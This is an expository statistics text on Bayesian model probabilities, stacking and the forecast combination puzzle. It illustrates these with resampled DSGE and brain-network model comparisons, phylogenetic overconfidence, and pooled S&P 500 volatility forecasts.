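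The two results concern different sample sizes. The simulations of Zischke and colleagues that agree with the theorem start at 500 observations, while the experiment with three regressions stops at 50, so it does not show whether or when the mixture would catch up. The sample size at which joint fitting overtakes stacking depends on how far apart the two methods' limits are. In the earlier example with two thirds of the data around 5 and one third around −5, joint fitting gains more than 10 nats per observation in the limit. About 98% of samples of ten contain observations from both groups, so joint fitting should do better there even with very few data. For the two strong volatility models in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, the gain was so small that estimation error could hide it in a much longer series.

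## Model weights in real applications

The experimenters in the previous section chose the true distribution, so they could measure how well each method did. With real data the true distribution is unknown, but an analyst can still check whether the weights stay similar when the sample changes slightly, and whether one combined forecast scores better than another on new observations. Analysts are often surprised that Bayesian model probabilities close to 0 or 1 can reverse in a slightly different sample, and that carefully estimated weights often predict no better than equal ones.

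### Near-certainty that depends on the sample

Central banks and finance ministries use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which derive the movements of an economy from the choices of forward-looking households and firms. Smets and Wouters published one of the best known in 2007. It describes seven economic series jointly, and they compared it with eight variants that fix some parameters at known values. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99, and the base model had 0.01.

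Oelrich and colleagues tested how much this result depends on the sample. They built 1,000 artificial data sets by drawing blocks of consecutive observations at random from the original series and joining them, then recomputed the nine probabilities for each. In a large share of these data sets a different variant had a probability above 0.9, and in some the base model did. Some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the data sets, and five different models did so at least once. Smets and Wouters had used the base model in the rest of their article, despite its probability of 0.01.

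Odds of 99 to 1 amount to a lead of only 4.6 nats over the whole sample. Resampling is also an imperfect substitute for new data. Each join between blocks breaks the dependence between neighbouring observations, which these models are meant to describe. Resampling slightly favours larger models too. If a restriction on one parameter is true, dropping it raises the maximised log-likelihood by 0.5 nats on average in new data and by about 1 nat in resampled data. That difference is too small to overturn a lead of 4.6 nats, but the effect of the joins is unknown.

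The other case comes from neuroscience, where dynamic causal models use brain scans to infer how brain regions influence one another during a task. A 2008 study of speech calculated where the sound signal enters a network of three regions. To two decimals, all the probability went to one region in the posterior temporal lobe. Oelrich and colleagues dropped a subject whose data duplicated another's, leaving 25 people, and the probabilities stayed the same. They then drew 10,000 new groups from these people with replacement. Most groups gave very strong evidence for the posterior region, but a sizeable minority gave very strong evidence for an anterior one, and few results fell in between.

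The expansion of the log posterior odds predicts this two-sided pattern when two models are nearly tied, because a random term that is typically many nats in size is rarely close to zero. The resampling shows that a different group of volunteers could have led to the opposite conclusion with the same apparent certainty, but it does not show which region is correct.

### What makes the odds so variable

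Oelrich and colleagues measure the problem by the variance of the log Bayes factor across data sets. The Bayes factor $B_{12}$ is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, so its logarithm equals the log posterior odds when the prior odds are even. They work out the variance for two normal linear regressions that assume the same known error variance $\sigma^2$, while the data come from a third regression with error variance $\sigma_*^2$:

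$$\operatorname{Var}(\log B_{12})=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $H_k$ is the matrix that turns the outcomes into model $k$'s fitted values, and $\hat\mu_k$ is $H_k$ applied to the true means. The squared norm in the last term is the sum of the squared entries of $H_1-H_2$. Apart from a factor for the prior, it equals the number of parameters that the two models do not share.

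The first term usually dominates because it grows with the sample size. In the earlier example, two unrelated regressors each contribute a variance of 1, the noise has variance 1, and each model uses one regressor. Each model leaves a variance of 2 unexplained, so suppose both assume $\sigma^2=2$ and a wide prior on the coefficient. At $n=100$ the first term is 50 and the second is 0.25, so the log odds have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 7.1 nats. The models are equally good, yet in about three quarters of data sets one of them gets a probability above 0.9. If both models assumed a noise variance of 1 instead, the standard deviation would double.

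The formula depends directly on how far apart the models' predictions are, not on how wrong the models are. Badly wrong models can still disagree more. If both miss the true means by a distance $d$, their fitted means can be up to $2d$ apart.

Model probabilities should be less prone to overconfidence when the models share most of their parameters, and some economic research fits this. Steel describes studies of why some countries grew rich. Several considered few models and credited a single cause, such as trade or the quality of institutions. Later studies that applied BMA to a wider range of models found that geography, trade and institutions all mattered. Model probabilities can also temper a conclusion that rests on a single model.

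The variants of the Smets–Wouters model, however, overlap almost completely, and their probabilities were still unstable. Oelrich and colleagues suggest an explanation by extending the formula to several outcomes at once. Two models may be nearly identical in most respects and still differ sharply on one combination of variables. This difference matters most when both models understate how much that combination varies. They cite an earlier study of a related model, in which forecast errors for employment almost entirely determined a joint measure of accuracy, although employment was among the variables that matter least to a central bank. Their formula covers linear regressions, so it makes this explanation plausible for the macroeconomic models but does not establish it.

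### Evolutionary trees

Biologists reconstruct how species are related by comparing DNA or protein sequences, and Bayesian programs attach a posterior probability to each candidate tree or to a group of species within it. These probabilities have a reputation for being too high. In *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005) found that, with real protein sequences, posterior probabilities reached 100% for groups that appeared in only about 80% of the trees fitted to resampled data by maximum likelihood. The gap alone does not prove overconfidence, since the share of resampled trees that contain a group is not the probability that the group is real.

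Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, trace the high posterior probabilities of evolutionary trees to near ties between misspecified models. Biologists cannot rule out such ties, because the trees they compare usually all rely on the same simplified model of how sequences change.

Overconfidence can increase with sequence length before it decreases. Suppose one of two trees is closer to the truth by 0.006 nats per site (a position in the aligned sequences), and the per-site difference in log-likelihood has standard deviation 0.3. With equal prior probabilities, and ignoring terms that stay bounded, the log odds in favor of the closer tree after $n$ sites are approximately normal with mean $0.006n$ and standard deviation $0.3\sqrt n$.

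| Sites | Closer tree gets over 95% | Farther tree gets over 95% | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 12% | 66% |
| 500 | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Misplaced certainty is most common at around 500 sites. At 100 sites the random term is often too small to produce a decisive result, and at 10,000 the gap between the trees outweighs it. A biologist who sees a probability of 99% cannot tell from that number alone which of these cases applies.

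### Equal weights that are hard to beat

Estimating good weights for a pool of forecasts should improve on simply averaging them, but in practice it often does not, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues trace the evidence back at least to a 1982 forecasting competition with 1,001 time series, in which the simple average beat the individual methods. In a later competition, M4, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series, and the median of four simple forecasts came sixth for point forecasts. In a 2013 study of economic growth and unemployment forecasts, few schemes beat the simple average. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* found the same for the volatility of the Dow Jones share index, where simple averaging improved forecasts dramatically at every horizon.

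Most of this evidence concerns point forecasts and squared error, so it does not directly test log-score stacking. The best-known explanation, from the same setting, is in Smith and Wallis (2009), *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, which attributes the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. If the best weight on each of two forecasts is one half, an estimated weight can only do worse on average. The expected loss from estimating the weight is then the average squared difference between the forecast with estimated weights and the simple average. Smith and Wallis also re-examined a study of forecasts around the 2001 recession and judged the simple average's advantage too small to matter in practice.

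Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derive the effect without assuming that equal weights are best. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be unbiased forecasts, and let $w$ be an estimated weight that is independent of both. The variance of the combined forecast is then the variance with $w$ held at its average, plus

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)\,\operatorname{Var}(y_1-y_2).$$

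If the weight is correlated with the forecasts, the combination is also biased. Equal weights have neither problem, so they can forecast more accurately than estimated weights even when they are not the best fixed weights.

Claeskens and colleagues simulated the kind of series described earlier, in which each value depends on the previous two, with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. Each forecast uses only one of the two previous values. The noise has variance 1, the weight is estimated from 30 observations, and the results are averages over a million repetitions. The table gives the variance of the forecast error. The middle method ignores the correlation between the two forecasts' errors and weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance.

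| $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the two forecasts are about equally good, estimating the optimal weight raises the error variance by 3 to 4%. When one forecast is much better, estimating the weight lowers the variance by about 16%. In the third row, the gain from using a better weight and the loss from having to estimate it cancel almost exactly, although the estimated weight on the first forecast averages 0.27, well away from one half. The bias is negligible in every case.

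In these simulations, estimating the weight from 28 past pairs of errors causes a loss of about 0.04 to 0.05, or roughly 1/28 of the total variance. This loss therefore behaves like the $1/(2n)$ loss in log score from weight estimation, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The inverse-variance method loses much less, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlation between the errors in short samples.

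### The break-even sample size

The coin example shows how much data stacking needs before its estimated weights beat equal weights. Let $g$ be the amount by which the optimal pool's expected log score exceeds that of equal weights. With two fixed candidates, stacking's expected log score is about $1/(2n)$ below the optimal pool's, so stacking overtakes equal weights at roughly $n=1/(2g)$. If the true probability of heads is $0.5+d$, then $g$ is about $2d^2$, and stacking overtakes equal weights after about $1/(4d^2)$ tosses.

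Confirming the gain takes about 16 times the break-even number of tosses. For small $g$, the difference between the two log scores on one new toss has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2g}$, so the average difference reaches two standard errors after about $8/g$ new tosses.

| True probability of heads | Optimal weight on the high model | Gain $g$ (nats per toss) | Tosses to break even | New tosses to confirm the gain |
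|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.0201 | 25 | 390 |
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.0050 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.0008 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Never | Never |

With ten candidates that all have positive optimal weights, the break-even sample size is about nine times as large for the same $g$, since nine weights are free instead of one. The puzzle is therefore not evidence against the convergence theorems. If the optimal weights are close enough to equal, stacking weights can converge to them and still predict worse than equal weights at every sample size an analyst will have in practice.

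### Daily share returns

Geweke and Amisano pooled six models of the S&P 500. The best single model, a volatility model with heavy-tailed shocks called t-GARCH, had a total log score of −9317.5 over 7,324 days. The runner-up, a mixture model whose components change over time, scored −9336.6. If these scores were treated as log marginal likelihoods, the odds for t-GARCH over the runner-up would be about 200 million to one. The comparison is only approximate, because each forecast uses a rolling window of 1,250 days and the total leaves out the early data.

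The best pool in hindsight scored −9264.8, nearly 53 nats above t-GARCH. Its weights depend on the whole period, so no forecaster could have used them. Geweke and Amisano therefore also re-estimated the weights every day from past forecasts alone. That pool scored −9267.8, 3 nats below the best pool in hindsight. This is about the loss expected from theory, since estimating two free weights lowers the score by roughly $1/t$ nats on day $t$, which adds up to 3.4 nats from the second year on.

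Equal weights on the three models that matter scored −9265.6, about 2 nats above the daily updated weights. This is another instance of the combination puzzle, although nobody in 1976 could have known which three of the six models to average. One of the six, a constant-volatility model, scored more than 1,200 nats below t-GARCH, and most of the benefit of estimating weights may come from excluding such models.

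Unequal weights on the three useful models would probably have gained little over equal weights. When equal weights are exactly optimal, choosing the two free weights in hindsight still raises the total score by about 1 nat on average through chance alone, and the actual rise was 0.8 nats. Even if the true gain were as large as 0.0001 nats per day, confirming it would take about 80,000 trading days, or more than 300 years.

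Large changes in the weights also had little effect on the score of a pool of two simpler volatility models, GARCH and EGARCH. The best weight on EGARCH in hindsight was 0.63, while the daily estimates averaged 0.39. Using the daily estimates instead of the hindsight weight changed the pool's total score by 2.2 nats, or 0.0003 per day.

### Tests of forecast accuracy

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, by Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), attributes the puzzle to how forecasters compare combinations. In the usual test, a forecaster estimates the models and weights on the first part of a series and scores the combination on the rest. The test statistic is the average difference in score between this combination and one with equal weights, divided by its standard error. The forecaster rejects equal weights if the statistic is large.

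Theorem 4.1 of the paper considers a fixed weight that differs from the optimal one by an amount proportional to $T^{-\xi}$:

- If $\xi<1/4$, the test detects the difference with probability tending to one.
- If $\xi=1/4$, the probability of rejection may be above or below the test's nominal level, depending on the size of the difference.
- If $\xi>1/4$, the probability of rejection tends to zero.

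The threshold arises because the expected score is flat near its maximum, so a weight error of $T^{-\xi}$ lowers the score by about $T^{-2\xi}$. The test can detect only differences larger than about $T^{-1/2}$, so it fails to detect the error when $\xi > 1/4$.

The standard deviation of the score difference shrinks along with the weight difference, so a power calculation should not treat it as fixed. For two fixed candidates whose weights differ by $\delta$, the average score difference is $\frac12A\delta^2$ and its standard deviation on one observation is $\sqrt A\,\delta$, where $A$ is the curvature of the expected score. Over $P$ test observations, the average difference is therefore $\frac12\sqrt{AP}\,\delta$ standard errors. By this calculation, power vanishes only when the weight difference shrinks faster than $T^{-1/2}$.

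The paper's simulations use series like those of Claeskens and colleagues, with half of each series for estimation and half for testing. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected equal weights with the log score as the criterion. The corrected test uses simulated critical values that account for the two estimation steps.

| Series length | Equal weights optimal: standard test | Equal weights optimal: corrected test | Equal weights not optimal: standard test | Equal weights not optimal: corrected test |
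|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.196 |
| 2,000 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.367 |
| 5,000 | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.687 |

The standard test never rejected. For two fixed candidates, a test that divided by the actual variability of the score difference should reject about 2 or 3% of the time even when equal weights are optimal, so the zero rejection rate may partly reflect how the simulations estimated the variance. In the design where equal weights were supposed to be optimal, a direct test of whether the weight equals one half rejected 17% of the time at length 1,000 and 55% at length 5,000. Because this rate rises with the sample size, the best weight in that design was probably not exactly one half.

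Either way, failing to reject equal weights is weak evidence that they are optimal. For the coin in the 0.52 row of the earlier table, it takes 10,000 new tosses to detect a real difference.

### Does fitting everything at once solve the puzzle?

Frazier and colleagues conclude that the puzzle comes entirely from fitting the models first and the weights afterwards, and that fitting both in one step avoids it. In their simulations, tests favoured one-step fitting almost every time as the series grew, even when the best weights for the separately fitted models were equal. In their pool of two volatility models for S&P 500 returns, described earlier, one-step fitting beat equal weights by 0.0115 nats per day, or 43 nats over the 3,772 test days from 2005 to 2019 (p = 0.00006). Optimised two-step weights did not beat equal weights (p = 0.83).

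This is good evidence for joint fitting in a long series, but the one-step combination gains by changing the models' parameters as well as their weights. It therefore gives no reason to expect estimated weights to beat equal weights on a given set of forecasts. A forecaster also cannot refit the models when the forecasts come from a survey or another institution. The coin models have no parameters, so a first step of parameter estimation cannot explain why equal weights still do better for the first 25 tosses.

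Frazier and colleagues extend their explanation to the volatility study, where the forecaster runs a single regression with no apparent first step. They point out that volatility is not observed directly, and that estimating it from returns within each day is itself a first step. They leave a full analysis to later work. Ordinary estimation error in the regression weights could also explain the study's result.

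### When the best weights change

Hendry and Clements explain the puzzle without relying on estimation error. If the process behind the data shifts, for example through a sudden change in a series' mean, weights fitted to the past may no longer be suitable, and a plain average may do better. More data do not fix this, since the older observations come from before the shift.

The S&P 500 reanalysis allows a rough comparison of these explanations. Equal weights scored 0.0022 nats per day above the optimised two-step weights. Estimating one weight from 3,783 days should lower the score by only about 0.0001 nats per day, so error in the weight is too small to explain the gap by a factor of about 17. A shift could produce a gap of this size, and the test period includes the 2008 financial crisis. But a p-value of 0.83 means the gap is less than one standard error, so chance is enough to explain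 it.

### What stays hidden in real data

Outcomes can be used to estimate a forecast's expected log score, but the KL divergence also contains the term $\int p_t\log p_t$, which cannot be calculated without knowing $p_t$. An analyst can therefore rank the S&P 500 forecasts without learning how far the best of them is from the truth. The optimal pool is also unknown. The weights that score best in hindsight only estimate it, and their score is too high by about 1 nat, the amount that two free weights gain by chance.

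Real data can still show that a model is false. If the t-GARCH forecasts were the true distributions, the daily updated pool would have finished 49.7 nats ahead of them with probability at most $e^{-49.7}$, which is less than one in $10^{21}$. Geweke and Amisano interpret the gain from pooling as a lower bound on the improvement possible with better models, including ones not yet invented. The data give no upper bound on that improvement.

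One also cannot tell from a single history whether the weights are converging. In the six-model pool, EGARCH's weight was still rising near the end of the three decades, while t-GARCH's was falling. Either slow convergence to fixed optimal weights or optimal weights that keep changing could produce this trend.
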